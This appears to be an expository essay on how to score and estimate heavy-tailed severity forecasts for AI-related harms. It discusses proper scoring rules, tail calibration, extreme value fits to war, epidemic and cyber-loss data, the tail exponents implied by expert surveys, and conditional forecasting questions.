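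The CRPS fails when the tail is so heavy that the mean loss is infinite. This happens when α is 1 or less, because the rare huge losses outweigh everything else in the average. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) therefore restricts its statement that the CRPS is proper to distributions with a finite mean. If B is right that α is 0.7, the expected CRPS in dollars is infinite for every forecast, including the true one, so an honest forecaster has no advantage in expectation. Ignoring losses below $1 billion doesn't help, because the largest losses cause the problem.

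Scoring the logarithm of the loss solves this problem. If losses above $100 million follow a power law with tail exponent α, the logarithm of the loss divided by $100 million has a mean of 1/α, which is finite for any positive α. Scoring the logarithm is the same as using the threshold-weighted score with w(z) = 1/z, which gives the range from $1 billion to $10 billion as much weight as the range from $10 billion to $100 billion.

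The change of scale can reverse a ranking. On the five losses above, the average CRPS in dollars is $284 million for A and $346 million for B, so A ranks first. With natural logarithms of the same losses, the averages are 0.532 for A and 0.527 for B, so B ranks first. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) has a similar reversal, in which one forecast of wind speed can have the better CRPS, but the other does once a cubic formula converts speed into power. The log score doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale adds the same amount to every forecaster's score.

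Averaging scores across different kinds of harm is also a problem, because the CRPS gives more weight to the forecasts with the most uncertain outcomes. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) explain this in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* and offer a rescaled version that corrects for it in the tail. An average CRPS in dollars over cyberattacks and small consumer frauds would mostly measure the cyberattack forecasts. Organizers of a forecasting contest on AI losses should therefore choose the scale before anyone forecasts, and a log scale is safer for losses that span several orders of magnitude.

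### Judging forecasters only after disasters

If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the earthquake that killed 309 people around the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. A court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, but Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

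Their simulation has 10,000 rounds. In each, a signal comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome is the signal plus noise with variance 2/3. The ideal forecaster reports the signal, the alarmist reports the signal plus 2.5, and a third forecaster ignores the signal and always reports 0.

| Mean squared error | All outcomes | Only outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
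| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Alarmist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all the rounds, the alarmist's error is about ten times the ideal forecaster's. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64, the alarmist has the smaller error. When an outcome is that high, the noise was usually positive, so the ideal forecast tends to be too low in those rounds, and adding 2.5 offsets the shortfall. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when the forecasters gave full distributions. The ideal forecaster's log score was 1.22 against the alarmist's 5.90 over all rounds, but 2.30 against 1.88 among the extremes.

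Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome y has density g(y), and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y). Her best report is then proportional to w(y)g(y) rather than her actual belief g(y). If the weight is 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else, she should put all her probability on disaster. Someone who sees a 2% chance of a $10 billion AI-enabled attack should report 100%, because her forecast counts only if the attack happens. This is the reverse of the incentive for extinction, where the best report was 0%.

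Real forecasting models respond in the same way. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, trained a model for 124 British weather stations with a score that gave more weight to errors when the observed wind was strong. On the most extreme winds in the test data, its CRPS was 26% better than an ordinarily trained model's. But it predicted extreme winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether they would occur was 18% worse.

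Choosing the test cases in some other way doesn't necessarily help. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems on heavy rain, meaning at least 20 mm in an hour. If the agency selects hours by the observed rain, by the two forecasts or by all three, the second system's developers can improve their expected score by misreporting. If it selects only the hours when the first system forecasts 20 mm or more, that system's developers can avoid the comparison by forecasting 19.9 mm. Taggart proposes scoring every hour and splitting the squared error into parts for different ranges of rainfall, each of which still rewards an honest forecast.

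### Why a conditional forecast is different

Scoring a severity forecast only when something bad happens doesn't encourage the same exaggeration, as long as the forecaster registered it in advance as a conditional forecast. Her forecast of size can't change the chance that the event occurs, so she does best by reporting the conditional distribution she believes. That distribution doesn't include the probability of the event, so she gains nothing by exaggerating it. An unconditional forecast does include that probability, and an evaluator who looks only at disasters discards all the cases that would count against a high one.

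The evaluator must select events only by the condition in the original question. A and B both described losses above $100 million. If a newspaper judged them only on losses above $1 billion, without adjusting their forecasts to that condition, it would count only the $1.6 billion attack, and B would lead by 0.85 nats. It would leave out the four smaller attacks, which together favour A.

An evaluator who wants to concentrate on losses above some higher threshold r can use one of two variants of the log score that Lerch and colleagues describe:

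- Conditional likelihood score: −log[f(y) / (1 − F(r))] if the loss y is at least r, and 0 otherwise
- Censored likelihood score: −log f(y) if y is at least r, and −log F(r) otherwise

The conditional score first rescales the forecast so that its probabilities above r add up to 1, so it measures only the shape of the tail. Two forecasters who agree on that shape get identical scores even if one thinks a loss above r has a 50% chance and the other thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance. The censored score treats all smaller losses as a single outcome, "below r", so it also measures how well the forecast predicts whether losses pass the threshold. For a single observation, it equals the conditional score plus the ordinary log score for whether the loss reaches r, which is the same split between severity and occurrence as before.

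In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with r set to 1.64, the ideal forecaster averages 0.164 on the censored score and the alarmist averages 2.205. On the conditional score, they average less than 0.001 and 0.093. About 95% of the alarmist's deficit therefore comes from predicting extremes too often, and the rest from misjudging their sizes. An evaluator who used only the conditional score would miss nearly all of that deficit. For AI losses, it seems best to publish both parts, since a single censored score could hide a severity error, as A's total did.

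Weighting a score toward the tail doesn't add evidence about the tail. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson implies that the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of their likelihoods, which is what the plain log score measures. Simulations by Lerch and colleagues confirmed this: for thresholds far out in the tail, tests based on the unweighted log score were much more powerful than weighted ones. Weighted scores are more useful when every forecast is somewhat wrong and the user cares mainly about large losses, but they still involve a trade-off. When Wessel and colleagues trained their wind model on the threshold-weighted CRPS, it got better at extreme winds and worse at ordinary ones.

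### What no score can detect

All proper scores have difficulty with the far tail. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function elicits the tail exponent, α. This means that when the possible distributions include mixtures of different tails, no rule for scoring a reported α against observed losses makes the true α the unique best report in expectation for every distribution.

They prove this by contradiction. Suppose such a score exists, and take one loss distribution with α = 2 and another with α = 1. A report of 2 has a better expected score than a report of 1 under the first distribution and a worse one under the second. Now mix the two, so that each loss comes from the second distribution with probability λ. The expected advantage of reporting 2 over reporting 1 is then a weighted average of its values under the two distributions. It changes continuously from positive to negative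 as λ rises from 0 to 1, so the two reports tie at some λ in between. But a mixture has the heavier of the two tails, because far enough out nearly every loss comes from the heavier component. Its exponent is therefore 1 for any λ above zero, so a report of 1 should have the strictly better expected score, which contradicts the tie.

Asking for the whole distribution instead of α doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under any proper score, a forecast with a much heavier tail than the true distribution can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Mixing a tiny amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one produces such a forecast. The only exception is when the true distribution is already as heavy-tailed as the allowed forecasts can be.

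In an invented example, one forecaster says that losses above $100 million follow a power law with α = 2. A second forecaster agrees about 999 events in 1,000 but thinks the remaining one comes from a power law with α = 0.5. If the first is right, their expected log scores differ by at most about 0.001 nats per event, so it would take at least 3,000 events on average to favour the first by 20 to 1. Yet the second forecaster thinks an event is about a thousand times as likely to cost more than $1 trillion as the first does. The expected loss per event is $200 million under the first forecast and infinite under the second.

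Ólafsdóttir and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it doesn't make scores useless for extremes. They point out that the same construction applies to ordinary statistics such as the variance, because mixing in a tiny component can change the variance by any amount while hardly changing the expected score. No method can use data to detect a component so rare that it has probably never appeared in them. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves say that users often don't need the exponent itself. They may want a high quantile, such as the loss that only one event in 100 exceeds, and a score can assess a forecast of that quantile.

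This reply is convincing for questions about losses within or near the range of past experience. It is less convincing for AI catastrophes, where the main disagreement may be about the kind of rare component that can't be detected in the data.

The log score could compare A's exponent with B's only because both assumed a pure power law from $100 million upwards. Under that assumption, even a $120 million loss is evidence about the chance of a $10 billion one. The mixtures in the proof violate the assumption, and the five observed losses do not test it.

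Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, offer a way to rely on it less. They divide each of the k largest losses by a cut-off, the (k+1)th largest loss, and use the ratios to score the power law that each forecast implies. As more losses are recorded, the cut-off rises, so the score uses increasingly extreme losses. Under standard assumptions, the ranking then comes to favour the correct exponent. The exponent with the best log score is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of tail heaviness.

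This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the score applies to a changing set of large losses, not to the original forecasts. The score still requires that the largest losses so far behave like even larger ones. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger ranked five power-law forecasts on American car-injury claims. The ranking stayed the same when they divided policyholders by one characteristic but changed when they used another. Pooling different kinds of AI incident could similarly obscure how forecasts compare.

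### Checking the tail directly

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several proper scores at once doesn't avoid the theorem's limit either. They suggest a test called tail calibration, which checks whether a forecaster's probabilities for extreme outcomes match what happens. It has two parts, both using a high threshold t.

The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. It should be close to 1, and a higher value means the forecaster underestimates how often outcomes exceed t.

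For severity, the evaluator takes each outcome y above t and calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The value z is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome no larger than y, given that it exceeded t. If she has the sizes right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, outcomes tend to be larger than she forecast, and her tail is too light. The evaluator then repeats both checks at higher thresholds.

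Neither check is enough by itself. A forecaster who doubles every tail probability passes the severity check because the shape of her tail is still right, but her occurrence ratio stays at one half. Allen and colleagues also construct a "misinformed forecaster" who is right on average about how often outcomes exceed each threshold, but whose forecasts are unrelated to which cases are dangerous. This forecaster fails the severity check because large outcomes are usually much larger than the forecaster expected.

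For A and B, with the threshold at $100 million, the natural equivalent of the occurrence ratio is the observed count divided by the expected count. That is 5/6 = 0.83 for A and 5/3 = 1.67 for B. The values of z for the five losses are:

| Loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| $150 million | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| $210 million | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| $400 million | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| $1,600 million | 0.96 | 0.86 |

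Both columns are spread about as evenly as one could hope with five numbers, so the check gives no reason to reject either forecaster's view of severity.

With more data, tail calibration can reveal a fault that an ordinary score does not. Allen and colleagues applied it to 81,548 rain forecasts for central Europe. Two of the methods they compared statistically corrected the same weather model. One used a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic version was about 1% better on average CRPS, but its tail was much too light, so choosing by CRPS alone would have meant picking the worse method for forecasting heavy rain.

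The heavier-tailed version did well on the graphs but had mixed results in formal tests. At a threshold of 15 mm, the p-value was 0.83 for severity and 0.04 for occurrence, which is weak evidence that it got the frequency of rain that heavy wrong. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) builds the check into a model's training, since optimising a proper score doesn't guarantee calibrated tails.

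A forecaster can also pass the check while knowing nothing about the case at hand, by always repeating the correct long-run distribution. An evaluator choosing between forecasters should therefore use the check alongside a score. The check also needs many extreme outcomes, and nobody would want to wait for that many AI disasters. The 15 mm threshold was at about the 99.5th percentile of past rainfall, so it probably left around 400 cases.

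### How slowly severity is settled

It is possible to calculate how many events an evaluator would need. Suppose losses above $100 million really do follow a power law with α = 1, and a rival forecaster says 0.7. They disagree fourfold about the chance that an event exceeds $10 billion, which is 1% for the first and 4% for the second. The average gap that each event opens between their log scores is

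ln(1/0.7) + 0.7 − 1 = 0.057 nats

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or 3.0 nats. At 0.057 nats per event, reaching those odds takes about 53 events, or half a century at one event a year. If the true value is 0.7 instead, each event yields 0.072 nats, and about 42 events are enough.

A and B are further apart, so their disagreement takes less time to settle. If A is right about everything, the evidence on severity favors A by 20 to 1 after about 25 events, which take 12 years at A's rate. If B is right, it favors B by 20 to 1 after about 17 events, or 17 years at B's rate. The evidence on occurrence reaches 20 to 1 sooner, in about 8 years if A is right and 10 if B is, partly because years without events also count as evidence.

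These figures are averages, and luck can outweigh them. In the comparison of α = 1 with α = 0.7, the gap after 53 events has a standard deviation of about 2.2 nats, and the wrong forecaster still has roughly a 9% chance of being ahead.

With a lower threshold, collecting enough events would take less time. With α = 1, about ten times as many losses exceed $10 million as exceed $100 million, so 53 events might take five years instead of fifty. But the smaller losses are informative about a $10 billion attack only if one power law covers the whole range, and a $10 million fraud may have little in common with an attack that shuts down a power grid.

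## Estimating the tail from few events

A forecaster who needs a severity distribution now can't wait half a century to observe 53 large losses. Statisticians developed extreme value theory to estimate the tail of a distribution from few events, and Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes. Its most common method, peaks over threshold, fits a curve only to the largest events.

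### Peaks over threshold, step by step

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. Their figures are the worked example in this section.

1. Choose a threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, whatever happens below it. If the threshold is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, hardly any events are left. Analysts usually plot the estimated tail exponent against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. Another popular graph, of the average excess over each threshold, doesn't work when the mean is infinite, as Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out. Cirillo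 and Taleb chose 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics.

2. Fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. For an event of size X, it gives

   P(X − u > w | X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ. The best-fitting values for epidemics were ξ = 1.62 and σ = 1.17 million deaths, so α is about 0.62.

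3. Read off the tail. Multiplying by the share of events above the threshold, here 25/72, gives the chance that any epidemic in the collection's range exceeds x deaths:

   P(X > x) = (25/72) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This comes to 6.7% for 10 million deaths and 1.7% for 100 million. These probabilities are conditional on an epidemic occurring, so an exceedance curve would also require the rate at which epidemics occur.

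4. Report the interval. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which puts α anywhere between 0.38 and 1.7.

The mean is infinite only if α is 1 or less, and this interval includes values on both sides of 1. Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, repeating this 10,000 times, and the estimates of ξ consistently pointed to an infinite mean. This tests whether the result is sensitive to errors in the historical records, but it doesn't address the possibility that the 25 large epidemics are an unrepresentative sample.

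### How much 10, 30 or 100 events can tell

The uncertainty is easiest to calculate for a pure power law above a known threshold. The estimate of α from n losses is then

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

For the five invented cyberattack losses in the previous section, with a threshold of $100 million, the estimate is 5/5.49 = 0.91. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 1.87 and includes both forecaster A's 1.2 and forecaster B's 0.7.

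Suppose the estimate of α is 1. The table shows the 95% interval for α and the implied chance that a loss above $100 million also exceeds $100 billion.

| Events | Interval for α | Chance of exceeding $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.71 | 0.0008% to 3.6% |
| 30 | 0.67 to 1.39 | 0.007% to 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.02% to 0.4% |

With ten events, the interval for the tail probability spans a factor of nearly 5,000, and even with a hundred it spans a factor of 15. Both intervals understate the uncertainty. The generalised Pareto distribution has a second parameter to estimate, which roughly doubles the standard error when ξ is near 1, so it takes about four times as many events to reach the same precision. The intervals also ignore the possibility that the tail isn't a power law.

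### Why the average loss is too low

When α is 1 or less, the true mean is infinite, so the average of any sample of losses, which is finite, is too low. When α is slightly above 1, the sample average is usually too low. If α is 1.1 and the threshold is $100 million, the true mean is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, or $1.1 billion. In half of all samples of 30 losses, no loss exceeds about $3.1 billion, and the average loss across those samples is only about $330 million. Losses above $3.1 billion account for about 70% of the true mean. With 1,000 losses per sample, the average loss across the half of samples with the smallest maximum losses is still only about $530 million.

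The epidemic record has the same problem. The average death toll per epidemic is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000, and the Black Death accounts for nearly 40% of the deaths. One more event of that size would raise the average by more than a third. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) therefore recommends working from the tail exponent instead of the observed mean, because the exponent is less noisy.

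### Caps and the shadow mean

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean can't really be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale before they fit the curve. If L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world's population, they replace each toll y with

z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

A toll of 100 million becomes 100.65 million, which is hardly a change, but z goes to infinity as y approaches H. They fit the generalised Pareto distribution to z, which has no upper limit, and convert back to find the mean of y. They call the result the shadow mean, because it isn't visible in the data:

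shadow mean = L + (H − L) e^c c^α Γ(1 − α, c), where c = ασ/H

Here Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which most statistical software can compute. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million and a sample mean of 13.9 million. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reports a shadow mean of 36.9 million and a sample mean of 17.7 million, after rescaling every death toll to today's population.

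The exact figures deserve some caution. For wars, the formula gives about 31 million with the published parameters. For epidemics, the 20.1 million matches a σ of about 0.21 million, which Cirillo and Taleb had adjusted to describe all 72 epidemics. The σ they fitted above the threshold gives about 57 million. All these estimates are well above the sample means.

A cap makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap. Forecaster B's exponent is 0.7 for losses above $100 million. If no loss can exceed $100 trillion, about a year's world output, the mean loss is $21 billion, although half of all losses are below $270 million. If the cap is instead $500 trillion, roughly the world's wealth, the mean rises to $34 billion. With the lower cap, 83% of the mean comes from losses above $1 trillion, which nobody has ever observed. Chen and Wang warn that bounding such models can give varying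 or even misleading results. Anyone who publishes a mean for a harm like this should also publish the cap.

### What the records of wars, epidemics and cyberattacks contain

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The reported exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 is for the probability density and equals α + 1, so α is about 0.53. Mistaking 1.53 for α would imply a finite mean, when the fitted tail has an infinite one.

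Cirillo and Taleb's collection of wars is much broader, with 565 conflicts since AD 1. It includes civil wars and mass killings by dictators, and it counts civilian deaths. From the 331 conflicts above 25,000 deaths, they estimate ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, so α is about 0.67. That is fairly close to Clauset's figure, given how different the data are, but the chance that a war above the threshold reaches 1,000 times the threshold is 2.6% with Clauset's exponent and 1.0% with theirs.

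Some of the choices behind these numbers are open to dispute. Clauset objects to rescaling by population, because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb admit that historians group many conflicts into one very large event under labels such as "the Mongol invasions", and that any rule for splitting them is arbitrary.

The dispute over epidemics is about the shape of the tail. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution, whose mean is finite, to the same 72 epidemics and found that it fitted as well as a power law. For the 21 largest, above about 350,000 deaths, the data couldn't distinguish the two. When he included smaller epidemics, the log-normal fitted significantly better. The estimated α also kept rising with the threshold, starting from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths,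 so there was no range of thresholds over which it was stable. Samples he simulated from the log-normal had the same pattern.

Corral's criticism is strong on whether the mean is infinite, but it matters less for the risk estimates a planner would use. Under his log-normal, an epidemic in the collection's range has about a 1 in 400 chance of killing a billion people, compared with about 1 in 250 under Cirillo and Taleb's curve. Capped at the world's population, the log-normal has a mean of about 14 million deaths, still nearly three times the average in the record.

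Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the cap by measuring deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had usable death tolls, and estimated ξ at 1.40 (α at 0.71). A single severity curve fitted the whole period, while the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza came once in 91 years at the rate of that time but would come once in 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019, a difference due entirely to the event rate.

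Cyber losses are more numerous but harder to observe. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with more than 132,000 events but could use only 3,792, because most had no recorded loss or lacked details of the company. Their estimates of α were mostly below 0.5, lower than the 0.6 to 0.7 in earlier studies that Chen and Wang cite. Companies often don't disclose cyberattacks, so the public losses may not be typical.

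Those are mostly losses to single companies. A catastrophe would probably hit many at once, so in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with several victims. They found more than 150, including four that earlier research had classed as catastrophes. Insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, so they ranked events by the number of victims and estimated α at 0.74. They then extrapolated to an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data, the breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit. They estimated that such an event would cost up to $200 billion and occur every 206 years on average. But when they resampled their data, the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years. A log-normal distribution fitted slightly better than the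 power law, though not significantly.

Counting victims instead of dollars can change the tail exponent. If the number of victims has exponent α, and the dollar loss grows in proportion to that number raised to the power b, the loss has exponent α/b. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reports that about one in ten American breaches of more than 10,000 personal records exceeds a million records, which implies an α of about 0.5. The paper cites two estimates of b, 0.76 for moderate breaches and 0.3 from a sample with larger ones. The exponent in dollars would then be about 0.66 or 1.7. Because the mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less, the second estimate implies that the same breaches could have an infinite mean in records but a finite mean in dollars.

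In 2018, Wheatley and colleagues also forecast how many records hackers would take in the United States in the second half of that year. Their median was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual total was near the median, which supports the middle of their forecast but gives very little evidence about whether the 5% was accurate.

### The exponent implied by LEAP's forecasts

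Forecasts imply a tail exponent even if nobody stated one. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey gave a 62% chance of an AI harm causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people, the medians were 1% assuming slow AI progress, 2% with no assumption about progress and 5% assuming rapid progress.

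If events arrive independently, these chances correspond to 0.968 expected events of the smaller kind and 0.010, 0.020 or 0.051 expected catastrophes. If a single power law connects the two sizes, then

α = ln(0.968 / expected catastrophes) / ln(820,000,000 / 50)

This gives exponents of 0.28 for slow progress, 0.23 with no condition and 0.18 for rapid progress. The 0.23 is the cleanest estimate because the 62% had no condition either. All three are much lower than any estimate for wars. With Clauset's exponent of 0.53, a 62% chance of 50 deaths would imply about a 1 in 7,000 chance of 820 million deaths, which is about 1/140 of the experts' 2%.

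The experts could still be right, because they may not have had a single power law in mind. They most often expected the smaller events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A failed power grid might kill 50 people or 5,000, but it is hard to see how it would kill 820 million. The catastrophe forecast probably reflects other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed 10% of humanity, which would make mid-sized events less likely.

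Two invented forecasts illustrate the difference. The first follows a single power law with an exponent (α) of 0.23. The second combines a power law for accidents, with an α of 1, and a separate 2% chance of an event that kills at least 820 million people.

| Deaths of at least | One power law | Accidents plus a separate catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 9% | 2% |
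| 820 million | 2% | 2% |

Both match the LEAP medians but differ tenfold on the chance of an event that kills at least 10,000 people, a size LEAP's questions didn't cover.

The wording of the questions also affects the estimate of α. An event could qualify as the smaller harm through dollar damage alone, so the 62% overstates the chance of 50 deaths. Correcting for this would make the implied tail heavier. If half of the expected events qualified only through damage, α would fall from 0.23 to 0.19. The catastrophe question could make the tail look too heavy, because it counts deaths over five years and could add up several events. But this seems unlikely to explain a 140-fold gap, so a mixture of mechanisms is the better explanation.

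### Does a single number mean anything?

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Taleb and his co-authors argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that a single number is a poor forecast of a heavy-tailed quantity, even when it looks reasonable. A planner learns little from the typical outcome because nearly all the harm comes from extremes, which the planner has to survive.

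Taleb had earlier made a related point with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. Their 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguishes yes/no predictions from exposures, where the loss depends on the size of the event. Most real-world exposures are vulnerable to extreme events and model errors, which have little effect on yes/no predictions.

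If losses follow a power law, a small change in the tail exponent α can change the mean loss much more than the chance of a large loss. If α falls from 1.2 to 1.1, the chance that a loss exceeds ten times the threshold rises from 6.3% to 7.9%, which would be a small error in a forecasting tournament. But the mean loss nearly doubles, from 6 to 11 times the threshold. If α falls to 1, the chance is still only 10%, but the mean is infinite. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on yes/no questions and be of no use to an insurer who has to pay the full loss.

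The epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who was on the other side of the Covid-19 debate, also wanted forecasters to give whole distributions instead of point estimates. But he thought that they should have to validate their forecasts against data, and that anyone who considers extreme outcomes must consider all of them, including the harm that drastic precautions might do. If action and inaction both have a bad worst case, appealing to the worst case doesn't settle what to do.

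Forecasters have replied that forecasting tournaments and Taleb's approach are complementary. Forecasters in tournaments try to catch as many real events as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid ruin. But a government can't guard against every conceivable disaster. To choose which ones to guard against, it has to judge how likely each one is, even if it doesn't write the probability down.

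Taleb is right about the mean, because when α is near or below 1, a point forecast of average harm mostly reflects the assumed cap. His argument is much weaker against quantiles and probabilities of exceeding stated thresholds, which are well defined however heavy the tail is. For example, LEAP's median expert expected that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Anyone can check both numbers against the FBI's total, but neither shows how likely a $1 trillion year is.

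### When another hazard's data can stand in

Most AI harms have too few large events to estimate α, so a forecaster may want to borrow an exponent. The table gives published estimates, mainly from Chen and Wang's review. The last column gives the chance that an event above the threshold reaches 1,000 times the threshold, if the tail is a pure power law.

| Hazard | α | Chance of 1,000 times the threshold |
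|---|---|---|
| Wars (deaths) | 0.53 to 0.67 | 1.0% to 2.6% |
| Epidemics (deaths or intensity) | 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Nuclear accidents (losses) | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Cyber risk (losses) | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | 0.03% to 0.8% |
| Earthquakes (losses) | 0.6 to 1.5 | 0.003% to 1.6% |

Disasters such as earthquakes are unlikely to be a good guide to the severity of AI harms, so an α of about 0.65 for other disasters is weak evidence about the α for AI. Even one kind of war seems to be a poor guide to the severity of another. Clauset left civil wars out of his sample, although they are about three times as numerous as wars between states, because they have different causes and relatively few of them become very large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), which compares wars between states with 264 civil wars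 since 1946, also finds that relatively few civil wars become very large, although they often last far longer.

Borrowing α is most defensible when AI changes how often an event starts but not how the harm spreads afterwards. Fraud and ransomware come closest to meeting this condition. If criminals use AI to send more convincing emails, the victims, the payment systems and the amounts available to steal are at first much the same as before. A forecaster could take α from existing cyber losses and adjust only the event rate for AI. The epidemics that Marani and colleagues studied are an encouraging precedent, since one severity curve fitted while the event rate varied ninefold. The assumption that α stays the same fails if AI lets one group attack thousands of companies at once, because the largest events would then grow faster than the small ones.

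Engineered pandemics are a harder case. The record of natural epidemics is relevant once a pathogen is spreading, but someone who designs a pathogen can select for lethality in a way that nature doesn't. However, Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics ended by vaccines or effective treatments, so their curve may overstate the risk in a world that can produce a vaccine within a year. These errors are in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

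Historical data are least useful for a loss of control over an advanced AI system. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. It distinguishes events that have happened, events that people have only imagined, and events that nobody has imagined yet. A borrowed distribution contains only the first kind. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

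A forecaster who borrows an exponent should state its source, use a range, and repeat the calculation with a lighter and a heavier tail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends updating risk models as incidents and test results come in, because the data are sparse and the tails heavy. For AI-enabled fraud, a few years of losses might be enough to correct a bad starting value. For a loss of control, an α between 0.5 and 1.2 puts the chance that an event grows to a million times the threshold between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 16 million, and even that range assumes that such an event would follow a power law.

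## Conditional questions and early indicators

When past losses aren't enough to determine how heavy the tail is, organisers can ask people directly. In a conditional question, they ask what would follow if an event happened, for example whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity if one occurred. They can also use conditional questions to link an indicator, a measurable quantity that resolves within a few years, to a harm that may never resolve.

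### Only one branch counts

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains the usual rule for scoring conditional questions. Each pair has a parent question and a child question, and people forecast the child twice, once for each outcome of the parent. In the site's example, the parent is whether the search engine Bing will reach a 5% market share, and the child is whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, will decline. If Bing falls short and Alphabet declines, the site scores only the "if not" forecast, as an ordinary question that resolved yes. The "if yes" forecast is void and doesn't affect the forecaster's score.

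Resolving a conditional question as "no" when its condition fails would change what people are forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives the condition probability a and, if it holds, gives the harm probability q. Under a proper score, her best report is q if a failed condition voids the question, but a × q, the chance that the condition and the harm both happen, if a failed condition counts as "no". Under the second rule, someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 9% chance, and a 30% chance of killing 95% of humanity if it happens, should answer 2.7%. Readers would take that as a judgment of how severe a catastrophe would be, when it mostly reflects how likely the forecaster thinks one is.

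### If AI causes a catastrophe, how bad would it be?

The forecaster Tamay (2018) started a series of such questions with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which covers a fall within any five-year period, whatever the cause. Later questions cover the cause and how severe each kind of catastrophe would be. The most relevant one here, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. It should resolve in June 2101.

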